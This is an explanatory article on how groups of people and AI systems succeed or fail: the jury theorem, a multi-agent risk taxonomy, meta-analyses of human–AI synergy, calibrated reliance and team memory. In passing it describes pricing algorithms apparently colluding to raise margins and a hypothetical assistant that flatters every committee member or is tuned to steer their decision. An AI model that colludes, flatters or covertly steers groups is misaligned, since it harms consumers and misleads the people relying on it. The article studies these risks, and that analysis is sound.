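# Coordination failures and manipulation in groups that combine humans and AI

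## What these systems are and what they are for

Collective intelligence is the capacity of a group to solve problems or judge questions. Researchers measure it by what the group produces, so a committee of capable people that makes a bad decision scores low. For most of the field's history, researchers studied only groups of people, such as juries, markets, scientific teams and the volunteers who write Wikipedia. Many such groups now include an AI system, often a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that learns to produce text by training on huge amounts of it). A human–AI group consists of two or more people and at least one AI system, all contributing to the same answer, decision or text.

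People set up these groups hoping that humans and AI will judge better together than either would alone. Sometimes they do, but a group can also do worse than its best member, and someone inside or outside the group can deliberately push it towards an answer its members would not otherwise have chosen.

### Pooled crowds and interacting groups

In their review of the field, *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) distinguish the "wisdom of crowds" from collective intelligence in a narrower sense. In a wise crowd, people hardly interact. They make judgements independently, and someone averages or counts them. Collective intelligence in the narrower sense comes from interaction, as members of a group talk, divide up the work and change course as they go. Cui and Yasseri acknowledge that the literature disagrees about where to draw the line between the two, and for simplicity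 they use "collective intelligence" for both.

Pooling works for a reason that the Marquis de Condorcet set out in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that each of n people (an odd number) picks the right one with probability p, and that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. Then the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

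where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k people out of n. With p at 0.6, a majority of three people is right 65 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven 75 per cent, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. The same sum also runs the other way. If p is 0.4, so that each person is a little more likely to be wrong than right, a majority of 101 gets the answer right only about 2 per cent of the time. Extra people help when they are individually better than a coin toss and make their mistakes separately.

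The philosopher Christian List gives a classroom example in *Q&A* (2026), an interview by Franklin and Rachman. In the 1990s Nicholas Miller, who studies how to combine votes into group decisions, used a set of multiple-choice exams at the University of Maryland to grade an imaginary student who always gave the most common answer in the class. This student scored far above the class average, and the real students didn't have to cooperate to produce that result.

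Researchers have no comparably neat theorem for groups whose members interact, but they do have a measure called the "c-factor", associated above all with the organisational psychologist Anita Woolley. It is a single score that predicts how well a group will do across a wide range of tasks, much as a general intelligence score does for a person. According to Cui and Yasseri's account of the research, the c-factor has no strong correlation with the average intelligence of the members or with that of the most intelligent member. It does rise with the members' average social sensitivity (roughly, how well they read one another), with how evenly they share the talking, and with the proportion of women in the group. These findings are only correlations, and they come from groups of people. It is unclear what an even share of the talking would mean when one member can produce ten pages in a few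 seconds.

The two kinds of group also fail in different ways. A pooled crowd loses its advantage when its members begin to copy each other, whereas an interacting group needs some copying and correcting. An interacting group fails when people do not know what the others are doing or when their parts of the work do not fit together.

### Three forms and five roles

The smallest of these systems is a team with an AI assistant, such as three engineers deciding whether a cracked beam needs replacing while one of them has a chatbot open on her laptop. Clay Shirky, who is responsible for AI in education at New York University, said at a 2025 panel that one person usually consults the tool privately and then announces its answer to everyone else (The UnPopulist, *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*).

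Crowd platforms are much larger, and most of their members never meet. Examples include Wikipedia and Community Notes, through which users of the social network X write and rate corrections to posts. Citizen science projects, in which volunteers tag and classify large datasets for researchers, are also crowd platforms. Cui and Yasseri write that software can match these volunteers to suitable tasks, merge nearly identical answers, and narrow the range of solutions that people still have to review.

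In a public deliberation, the people affected by a decision say what they think, read what others think and look for something most of them can accept. Taiwan is the usual example. The UnPopulist credits AI with "very promising results" there in building consensus on polarised issues, but that is an editor's line above a transcript and isn't backed by any measurement. In a hypothetical case, a city asks 2,000 residents whether it should close a shopping street to cars.

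An AI system could take part in that consultation in at least five ways. As an adviser to one member, it answers a shopkeeper who asks how the closure would affect his trade, and he brings the answer to the meeting. As a full member, it submits its own traffic forecast, which the city weighs alongside its engineers' forecasts. As a drafter, it writes the first version of the proposal for people to amend. As a mediator, it summarises what the two camps have said and offers them statements to accept or reject. As a delegate, it speaks, votes or negotiates for a resident who has stayed at home.

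One product can fill several of these roles at once, and each role carries different risks. Bad advice misleads one shopkeeper, and his neighbours may correct him. If a mediator's summary leaves out an objection, all 2,000 residents miss it. A delegate can commit an absent person to something she has never read.

### The case for combining people and AI

The simplest argument for combining people and AI is that they are good at different things. Cui and Yasseri argue that AI systems can process large volumes of data while people understand context, culture and responsibility, so the two together can outperform either alone. This is called synergy; if the combination outperforms only the people, it is called augmentation. They cite studies in which mixed teams scored higher than all-human teams, which is enough to show augmentation but not synergy. The argument also depends on limits of AI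 that can change. In 2024 Cui and Yasseri wrote that AI could not interpret the contextual and cultural meanings of language, and people have less to add as models get better at this.

A group of writers at Google makes a more ambitious argument. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think the old picture of the "singularity", in which a single giant mind improves itself until it has left everyone behind, is almost certainly wrong in its most basic assumption. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, instead expect the next major transition in the history of life to be social, because earlier ones, from multicellular bodies to human culture, were highly social. Artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks that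 people can) may then arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. An agent here is an AI system that acts on its own towards a goal. People are part of these societies too, so the main task becomes learning to govern them and live in them.

*Agent networks* (Neely, 2026), a commentary by an adviser on AI governance, quotes the essay's claim that the intelligence of such a network would lie in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold", the arrangement that passes work between models, tools and people. A good scaffold can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter, and on this view performance depends little on whether a human, an AI system or a mixed group fills a given role.

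The evolutionary argument is an analogy, and it suffers from selection bias. We can observe the cells and societies that combined successfully, but most of the combinations that failed left no trace. The record can therefore show that combining can bring large gains, but a hospital or a city council can't use it to predict whether its own mixture of people and software will succeed. The claim about scaffolds is much easier to test, since anyone can run the same task with and without the scaffold.

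Neely accepts that who or what fills a role doesn't matter for the quality of the output, but argues that a named person must own the system and be accountable for it. List's work on group agents also bears on accountability. A crowd moving through a public space can show patterns that no walker planned, but he does not count it as a group agent. He told Franklin and Rachman that a group agent needs a representation of its surroundings, goals, and the capacity to act on those surroundings to pursue its goals. Companies can meet these conditions, and a court can hold a company liable even where no single employee is to blame. Without a legal mechanism like this, there is a "responsibility gap", in which nobody answers for a harm. List regards company law as a template for AI, but warns that not all of it will carry over. For instance, a company can be fined, but it is less obvious what could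 be taken from a temporary group of agents and people as a penalty.

The other part of the case is about power. Saffron Huang, who studies the social effects of AI at the company Anthropic, co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which wants the public to take part in decisions about AI. On the panel that The UnPopulist published, she criticised two popular answers to the economic effects of AI: a universal basic income, and a "windfall clause" under which an AI company that had grown enormous would give away a share of its profits. She said both come after the fact and leave people dependent on a company that may have no reason to keep honouring the bargain. She prefers "pre-distribution": teaching people to use AI, giving them the capital to access it, and letting cities and cooperatives own some of it, early enough that ordinary people still have a say.

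Mike Masnick, the panel's moderator, recalled a related remark by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, that the internet and democracy are the same thing. The remark fits Taiwan, where the two arrived at about the same time. Tang and the economist Glen Weyl have developed this idea into a programme they call Plurality, which is about technology that helps people cooperate across their differences. Masnick added that the tools must empower their users and stay out of the control of billionaires, companies and governments.

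Together, these ideas lead to using human–AI groups to help make decisions about AI itself. A few companies make most of the decisions about how AI systems behave and who gains from them, yet those decisions affect nearly everyone. If software can help thousands of people read, sort and draft, then thousands of people could in principle take part. The case for including them rests on legitimacy as much as accuracy. The public could deserve a say in how AI develops even if its judgement were no better than the engineers', and evidence that groups judge well would not by itself show that anyone ought to obey them.

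### Four ways for a group to fail

When a group of humans and AI systems produces a bad result, the remedy depends on the kind of failure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the most systematic classification. It classifies failures by whether cooperation is desirable and whether the agents' objectives are identical, mixed or opposed. The report covers only systems of several AI agents, so applying it to mixed groups is an extension, but its logic does not depend on whether the members are human or AI.

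Miscoordination is failure among agents that want exactly the same thing. Teammates who win or lose together meet this condition, but two runners who each want the gold medal do not. To show that miscoordination can happen, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, to make way for ambulances by pulling over to the right, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, a convention that they attribute to India. The general-purpose versions failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31. The experimenters built in the clash, so the results are little evidence of how often such clashes occur in practice, but they show that two agents can block a road even when each is competent by its own rules.

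In this classification, conflict means any outcome among agents with partly different aims where at least one could have done better without another doing worse. Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models sustained the resource in only 54 per cent of cases.

Collusion is cooperation that nobody else wants, usually in secret and at a third party's expense. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues read this as a strong sign that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

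The scheme has a further, separate group for failures that come from incompetence or vulnerability and have little to do with what the agents want. Plain error belongs in this group. Manipulation means changing a group's output by hidden methods that its members would reject if they knew about them. It does not fit into a single category, because it overlaps with collusion when several members secretly work together against the rest, but not when one member acts alone.

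For groups of people and AI, then, four kinds of failure are worth keeping apart. The street consultation can supply an example of each.

| Kind of failure | What happens | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination failure | Shops and the bus company would both accept a closure on Saturdays or on Sundays. The shops prepare for Saturday, the buses for Sunday. | One side announces a day |
| Conflict of aims | Residents want quiet and shops want deliveries. Both would gain from a closure after 11 a.m., but each holds out for more. | A bargain, and a way to make both sides keep it |
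| Manipulation | A property developer posts 300 comments under invented names. | Exposing the comments and discounting them |
| Plain error | A faulty sensor undercounts the traffic, and everyone reads the figures in good faith. | A better sensor |

The first two are the easiest to confuse, because in both the group misses a result it could have had. A simple way to tell them apart is to let everyone talk. Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents have the same preferences and can communicate, one of them need only announce a plan, since the announcer has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to depart from the plan. When the agents' aims conflict, an announcement isn't enough, because the announcer may lie and the others may not follow the plan.

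### Three hard cases

Suppose the five members of the city's transport committee each consult the same assistant, and it agrees with all of them. It tells the two opponents of the closure that they are right to worry about local trade, and the three supporters that they are right about air quality. All five would have accepted the 11 a.m. compromise on Monday, but by Friday none of them will.

On the panel in The UnPopulist, Shirky attributes this sort of flattery to the way developers tune their models. They repeatedly show people two answers and ask which they like better, and people like to hear that they are right. If so, nobody was trying to influence the committee's decision. The members still wanted compatible things but ended up with incompatible positions, which makes this a coordination failure. It would probably shrink if they compared their transcripts. One could object that this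 meets the literal definition of manipulation, because the influence was hidden and the members would have rejected it. The dispute is over whether manipulation requires somebody with an aim. It is practical to say that it does, because when there is no culprit, looking for one wastes time, and the repair has to happen in the training of the model. If the developer had tuned the assistant to talk committees out of street closures, the same five conversations would have been manipulation.

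In the second case, 100 users have rated a note that corrects an influencer's post, and 60 of them found it helpful. The influencer publicly asks his followers to vote the note down, and 80 of them do. The note now has 60 favourable ratings out of 180, or 33 per cent, so it would disappear on a platform that went by simple majority.

He hid nothing, so this is not manipulation. It is a conflict of aims between users who want accurate corrections and followers who want him to look good. It also resembles collusion without the secrecy, because the platform asked for separate judgements and received a coordinated one. The case is hard because a reader who sees only the tally cannot tell that 80 of the votes came from one appeal, even though the appeal is public. If he had made it in a private channel and told his followers to pose as neutral raters, it would be manipulation. In the open version,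 purging fake accounts would achieve nothing because all 80 voters are real people, so the platform would have to change how it counts votes.

Nobody intends harm in the last case. Five reviewers check claims for a public agency, and each is right 80 per cent of the time when working alone. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time, by Condorcet's formula. Then all five start to follow the same AI model, which is also right 80 per cent of the time and has a bias that its makers never noticed. Each reviewer is as accurate as before, but the majority is now right only 80 per cent of the time, because all five go wrong on the same claims.

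Each individual mistake is a plain error. The loss of 14 percentage points is a coordination failure, because it comes entirely from how the contributions combine, and the reviewers could have avoided it by forming their own views first. If the reviewers could not have judged the claims without a model, and every available model had the same slant, no better result would have been possible and the loss would have been plain error too. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures of this kind among their risk factors, the conditions that can lead to several sorts of failure. That seems right, because anyone who discovers the slant can word a false claim to suit it, and all five reviewers will then let the claim through.

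## Why a human–AI combination often does worse than its better half

The five reviewers at the public agency lost accuracy because they all followed the same model. A single reviewer working with one model can lose accuracy too. In most published experiments, people who use an AI system do better than people who work without one. But when researchers also test the AI system by itself, the pair does worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

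### Two comparisons with different baselines

H is the average score of people working alone on a task, A is the AI system's score alone, and C is their combined score. Augmentation means C > H, while synergy means C > max(H, A), so the combination must beat whichever partner scores higher alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 of 100 cases correctly, a program diagnoses 85, and the doctor using the program diagnoses 80. The program helps the doctor get ten more cases right, but the hospital still gets five fewer right than it would with the program alone, because the doctor makes the final decision.

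The comparison that matters depends on what the hospital is free to do. If the law requires a doctor to decide, the program alone is not an option, so augmentation is the right test. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone accept this but argue that most people who talk about the potential of human–AI systems have synergy in mind, since otherwise they would use the better of the two.

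Experiments measure performance in many ways, such as accuracy, speed or the marks that judges give to an essay. To pool them, researchers convert each result into Hedges' g:

g = J · (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the average scores in the two conditions, s is the standard deviation of the scores (how widely they typically spread around their average), and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small experiments to overstate the difference. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points and the AI users average 5 points more, g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For measures such as errors or time taken, where less is better, researchers reverse the sign. However, g doesn't show the practical size of an effect. A g of 0.5 could mean a difference of two percentage points on a task where scores are close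 together, or twelve on a task where they vary a lot.

### What the experiments found

The largest collection of evidence is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of other studies. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built it to update itself, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The researchers assembled 1,759 records in June 2026, and the agents then followed citations to and from the qualifying papers until they had 15,495. The agents kept 2,403 of these after screening titles and abstracts, and included 420 after reading the full text. To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed, be in English, and report how well people did a task both with and without generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It did not have to test the AI alone.

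By October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 effect sizes from these papers, each representing one comparison, with some experiments supplying several. The combinations did better than people working alone (g = 0.53, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user scored higher than about 70 per cent of the people without AI. Only 171 of the effect sizes, about 9 per cent, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, the combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

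The two averages come from different sets of experiments, so we can't subtract one from the other and conclude that AI alone beats people alone by 0.88 standard deviations.

The same team's 2024 meta-analysis does not have this problem, because it included only experiments that measured the people alone, the AI alone and the combination. It covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older systems that classify things rather than generate text. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.23). The two collections share almost no studies and largely cover different kinds of AI, so it is reassuring that both results have the same sign. It would be more reassuring if a different team had done the second analysis, since the two share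 a statistical model and many other choices.

In the 2024 result, human–AI combinations scored a little higher than AI alone on average (g = 0.30), though the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62, so there may be no difference. They did worse only when compared with whichever partner was better in each comparison, which was the human in 121 of the 370 comparisons. MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024), therefore gives a common but slightly inaccurate summary when it says that human–AI teams didn't surpass AI systems operating on their own.

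Results also vary widely around the averages. In both meta-analyses, more than 90 per cent of the variation comes from something other than sampling error. In 140 of the 2024 collection's 315 results on decision accuracy (44 per cent), the combination did better than either partner alone. A hospital therefore can't predict its own results from the average.

There are several reasons to be careful with the −0.35. It rests on 54 experiments, and when Vaccaro and colleagues removed the eight outliers, it shrank to −0.20, still clearly below zero. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination. If a person and an AI system are equally good, chance will make one of them score higher in any given experiment, and the combination is then compared with that higher score. With 25 people in each condition, and as much noise in the AI's score as in the people's, this raises the baseline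 by about a tenth of a standard deviation. That is too little to explain the whole result, and the bias shrinks as the real gap between the partners grows.

The agents may have made mistakes. An auditing agent built on another company's model rechecked random samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes. But finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about one paper in ten. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. Among the experiments behind the 0.53 figure, smaller ones reported larger gains, which may mean that some small studies with disappointing results were never published.

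### Fake reviews and calibrated reliance

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports an experiment that shows how a human–AI pair can do better than one of its members but worse than the other. Three groups of about 25 workers each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read 30 hotel reviews and judged whether each writer had really stayed at the hotel. One group worked alone, a second saw an AI system's verdict on each review, and a third saw the verdict plus a warning about the types of review where the system did badly. The AI was a mock-up whose mistakes the experimenters had chosen beforehand. It was right on 22 of the 30 reviews, or 73 per cent, but they told participants that it was 90 per cent accurate.

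According to figures in the 2024 meta-analysis, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the combination 69 per cent. The combination therefore did 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone.

Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that the person and the AI make their mistakes independently. Multiplying the probabilities then gives four kinds of review:

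| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 40% | 33% |
| AI wrong | 15% | 12% |

A review is either genuine or fake, so whenever the two disagree, one of them is right. They disagree on 48 per cent of reviews. If the person sides with the AI in a share p of these disagreements, and does so equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, the accuracy of the combination is

0.40 + 0.33p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.55 + 0.18p.

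An accuracy of 0.69 implies that p is 0.14/0.18, or about 0.78. Someone who overruled the AI in 22 per cent of disagreements, chosen at random, would therefore do about as well as the participants did. The highest score possible when overruling at random is 73 per cent, which requires never overruling the AI. Someone who always sided with the right party would score 88 per cent, missing only the 12 per cent of reviews that both got wrong.

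The formula holds whether or not the partners' mistakes are independent, because blind mixing always gives a weighted average of 55 and 73. The 88 per cent figure, however, assumes independence. If people missed every review that the AI missed, even a perfect choice between the two would give only 73 per cent, and if they never missed the same review, it would give 100. The room for synergy therefore depends on how much the partners' mistakes overlap.

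People's reliance on an AI is well calibrated when they follow it where it is right and not where it is wrong. Describing this takes two rates, which a single p combines. When the person and the AI disagree about a review, the AI is right 69 per cent of the time, so overruling it helps only if the person has reason to think this case is an exception. To beat the AI alone, people must reject its wrong answers at more than 2.2 times the rate at which they reject its right ones, because the right ones are 2.2 times as common in these disagreements. Someone who accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones would judge 76 per cent of all reviews correctly. Many pairs of rates would give the combination's overall accuracy, which is also 69 per cent, so the p of 0.78 gives a sense of scale but doesn't measure what the participants did.

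The 69 per cent very probably belongs to participants who saw warnings giving the AI's accuracy on the type of review in question. Cabrera and colleagues give the gain of the group with warnings over the people alone as an interval from 6 to 22 points, and its middle, 14, is exactly the distance from 55 to 69. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary reviews, but on only two of five very short ones and one of five that were full of exclamation marks. A participant who accepted its verdict on the ordinary reviews and reversed it on the ten flagged ones would have got 26 out of 30 right (87 per cent) without being able to spot fakes. Yet the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the flagged reviews. Most of the gain came from people following the AI more on the ordinary ones. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know what to do with a warning.

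When the researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of birds, the mock-up was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone scored 81 per cent and the combination 90. Choosing between the two answers at random would have produced a score between 73 and 81, so people must have been selective about when to follow the AI. However, participants who saw the AI's answer without a warning were significantly worse at identifying two species of woodpecker that people could tell apart on their own. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, which would explain both results.

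Medicine has examples of people trusting AI too much and too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a mammography study in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions from a supposed AI, and their accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. It also describes a trial of diagnostic reasoning in which physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 for physicians without it and 92 for GPT-4 alone. The physicians who had GPT-4 apparently made little use of it.

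### What separates gains from losses

In both meta-analyses, the relative ability of the human and the AI was the feature of experiments most strongly associated with better or worse results. In the 2024 collection, combinations beat both partners when the human was better alone (g = 0.46) and fell short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In the later meta-analysis, AI helped people most when it was the stronger partner, mainly on tasks that involve choosing an answer.

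Part of this is arithmetic. Let A and H be the accuracy of the AI and the human working alone. If people follow the AI in a share p of disagreements, regardless of whether it is right, they gain p(A − H) over working alone and lose (1 − p)(A − H) compared with the AI. Both the gain and the loss grow as the AI's advantage grows, so a company can report ever larger benefits from its assistant while doing increasingly worse than the assistant would unaided. Blind following can't explain the gains when the human is stronger, because it would then make people less accurate. In those experiments, people must have had some ability to pick the cases where the AI was right.

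The type of task also made a difference in the 2024 analysis. The effect size g was −0.27 for decisions and 0.19 for creative work such as writing summaries or making images, though the creative estimate comes from only 34 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. The paper's explanation is that creative work has separable parts, some needing insight and others mostly routine, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers.

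One remedy may be to divide the work in advance. One experiment in the 2024 collection trained a model to classify images and to predict how well a human would classify them. The model classified the images on which its predicted accuracy was higher than the human's, and passed the rest to a person. Together they got 84 per cent right, compared with 67 per cent for people alone and 75 per cent for the AI alone. The person no longer had to judge when to trust the machine. But dividing the work badly can lower its quality. In another experiment, an AI drafted summaries of online posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, while those people wrote themselves scored 5.8.

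Only three experiments in the 2024 collection divided the work between humans and AI beforehand, too few for a firm result. In 2026, with more studies, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with greater augmentation and greater synergy. They treat this finding as exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

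In the 2024 analysis, it made no detectable difference whether the AI explained its answers. In the later collection, explanations were associated with greater augmentation, but no matching link with synergy was reported. This may be because explanations make people more likely to follow the AI without helping them judge when it is right. Cabrera and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which explanations led people to follow an AI more whether it was right or wrong. If the AI is the stronger partner, a higher p is enough by itself to improve on people working alone, but not to produce synergy.

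### Do these results apply to groups?

Most of this research pairs one person with one AI, while a human–AI group has at least two people. The unit in the 2024 meta-analysis was the individual human. Applying its averages to a committee is therefore an extrapolation that could mislead in either direction, since colleagues may catch a bad override or persuade each other to make one.

Adding people also changes the human baseline. If three people judge hotel reviews independently, each with an accuracy of 55 per cent, Condorcet's formula gives their majority an accuracy of only 57 per cent. Matching the AI's 73 per cent would take nearly forty people. A small team therefore faces much the same problem as an individual, while a large crowd of independent judges could be more accurate than the AI. Whoever makes the final decision still has to know when to side with the people and when to side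 with the AI.

Another objection is that few experiments test the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that those that do may differ systematically from the rest. Researchers have most reason to run that test where they expect the AI to do well. This is a good reason not to generalise the −0.35 to every use of AI, but it isn't evidence of synergy, because an experiment without an AI-only condition can't detect synergy.

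Average scores also leave out how serious each error is. A radiologist who lowers a clinic's average accuracy by two points may still be worth having if she catches the rare mistake that would kill someone. The 2024 paper makes this point and recommends measures that weight errors by their severity.

The evidence that seems to contradict the meta-analyses most directly comes from real teams. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day workshop held in 2024 with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Participants were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Everyone worked on a real problem from their own business unit, such as developing a new product or package. Expert judges scored the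 quality of each proposal without knowing which condition it came from.

Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. The gains from AI are evidence of augmentation in realistic work. The participants were experienced, and they had something at stake because the best proposals went to the heads of the business units. But none of the four conditions was AI alone, so it is unclear whether the professionals added anything to what GPT-4 would have proposed by itself. The results are therefore compatible with the negative synergy found in the meta-analyses.

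The gain from AI is also uncertain for teams. Pairs with AI scored about 0.15 higher than pairs without it, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.242). Adding a human colleague raised scores by 0.24 for people without AI, but by only about 0.02 for people who already had it. The AI may have supplied some of what the colleague would have brought. Without AI, technical staff leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but this difference disappeared among individuals who used it. A second person might still help in ways that a single day's scores don't capture, such as by maintaining the team's knowledge of who is good at what.

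The workshop also measured how well people chose among their ideas. Each person or pair produced five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50 per cent of the time and people with AI about 37 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for picking at random. The ideas that AI users chose were still better, because their five were better to begin with. But a group also needs to choose well when its members and its AI disagree.

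## Who knows what, and who checks

To choose well when its members and its AI disagree, a group has to know whose judgement to trust on the question, and someone has to check the AI's answer before the group acts on it. The AI can make both harder, even when most of its answers are right.

### Transactive memory and shared mental models

People on a team remember some things themselves, and for the rest they remember whom to ask. Transactive memory is a group's shared directory of "who knows what", a description by the psychologist Daniel Wegner that is quoted in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026). The paper breaks it into three processes: members learn where expertise lies (encoding), stay aware of it (storage), and use it to get information from the right colleague (retrieval).

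Suppose Ana, who sits on the city's transport committee, needs to know whether buses can turn in a side street. She remembers that Tomas used to plan bus routes, so she asks him. He says they can, except on school mornings, when parked cars block the corner. Ana also learns that Tomas knows about school traffic. Tomas learns that someone is thinking of using the side street, and can object before the plan is finished.

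*When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) lists three signs of a working transactive memory from earlier research by Lewis: members specialise in different things, find each other's expertise credible, and coordinate their work. The paper notes that later researchers have treated all three as necessary. For example, if Ana knew about Tomas's old job but thought he had been bad at it, she wouldn't ask him.

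A shared mental model is team members' common understanding of the task and of one another. According to *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), people with similar models can accurately predict what their teammates will need and do. If everyone on the committee understands that the police must approve a closure before the city announces it, Tomas will send the police his route map without being asked. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) links such models to "shared situation awareness", which teammates have when they notice the same things, interpret them the same way and expect the same things to happen next.

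A team needs both. Transactive memory is useful because members know different things, while a shared mental model consists of what they all know.

### When the assistant replaces a colleague

Now suppose Ana asks a chatbot about the side street instead. It tells her that buses can turn there, which saves Tomas five minutes. But she learns nothing about Tomas, and he doesn't hear about the plan. If the chatbot has no information about school mornings, she also misses the exception and has no reason to suspect there is one.

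Ana's colleagues may be doing the same thing. Ben asks his assistant whether buses can turn safely in that street, and the assistant advises against it. Both answers are defensible, because Ana and Ben asked different questions and supplied different details. Each brings a confident answer to the meeting without knowing that the other also asked an assistant. Both are better informed than before, but they have less shared understanding.

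Private consultation also makes it harder to find out who is good at what. Suppose Ana answers 90 per cent of questions about noise correctly, each of her four colleagues 60 per cent, and the assistant 80 per cent. If all five bring the assistant's answers to meetings, they will all appear to be right 80 per cent of the time, and the committee will never discover that it should listen to Ana when she disagrees with the assistant.

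One remedy is for members to write down their own answers before they consult the AI. Over 20 questions, Ana would get about 18 right and each of the others about 12, which would usually be enough to pick her out. The record would also show the topics on which people tend to be right when the AI is wrong, which they need to know to rely on the AI selectively. The method takes time on every question and works only where the group eventually finds out the correct answer. It could also make people stubborn about what they have written. The argument for it here is based on reasoning about how groups learn, so a team would do well to try it on a small scale first.

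The evidence on how AI affects real teams is mixed. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* describes research by Bienefeld and colleagues on intensive-care teams that had an AI diagnostic agent. When teams used the agent as a source of knowledge, they came up with more new hypotheses and members spoke up more often, but only in teams that were already performing better than the rest. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) cites Schmutz and colleagues (2024) for the finding that adding AI to teams often reduces coordination, communication and trust.

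One possible explanation for both findings is that good teams already know how to fit a new source of knowledge into their work, while weaker teams let it replace conversations they needed to have. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* cites McWilliams and Randolph (2024), who found that transactive memory increases trust in AI systems, which in turn leads people to share more knowledge. That fits the first half of the explanation, but it remains a hypothesis because good teams may do most things better.

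### Effects on language and attention

In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) tested whether an AI assistant affects how people talk to each other. In their first experiment, 97 people, mostly students, used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. The researchers set it to suggest warm, empathetic replies to some participants and formal replies to others. An interviewer who didn't know which version each participant had used then talked with them for about five minutes about how a team should handle complaints.

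People discussing complaints will use words such as "response" whatever their chatbot wrote. To allow for this, Riedl and colleagues compared each person's speech with the words their own chatbot had used, and with the words a randomly chosen participant had seen from the other version. The average utterance shared 3.00 words with the speaker's own chatbot and 2.79 with the other version (p = 0.0185). The difference is small, about one extra word in every five utterances, but it appeared in face-to-face conversation when the chatbot was no longer present.

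Colleagues whose assistants phrase things differently may therefore bring slightly different vocabularies to a meeting. The experiment didn't test two such people together, so it is unclear whether they would misunderstand each other or quickly settle on the same terms.

The second experiment put 69 people in 20 teams of three or four. Each team spent 40 minutes on a video call working out the hidden rules that made some treasure chests cursed. At fixed intervals, a voice assistant played recorded messages. Some teams heard useful hints and others heard misleading or irrelevant ones, in either a human or a robotic voice. For each object in the puzzle, the researchers counted how often the team used the assistant's name for it rather than another name.

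After the assistant mentioned one of the puzzle's main elements, the share of mentions that used its term for that element rose by 6 percentage points on average, and by 15 points when it gave useful hints in a human voice. Teams that heard unhelpful messages hardly adopted its terms for the main elements, but their use of its terms for minor ones, such as the gems, rose by about 11 points. Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned. These effects appeared even though 77 per cent of participants did not regard the assistant as a member or leader of the team.

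People unsurprisingly talk about a chest after hearing a hint about it, and Riedl and colleagues think printed instructions would probably have similar effects. They argue that AI differs in its scale and in how hard it is to review everything it produces. The finding matters for a team with limited time, because discussing the topic the assistant raised leaves less time for something a colleague noticed. Whether someone could exploit this with a deceptive assistant is a separate question.

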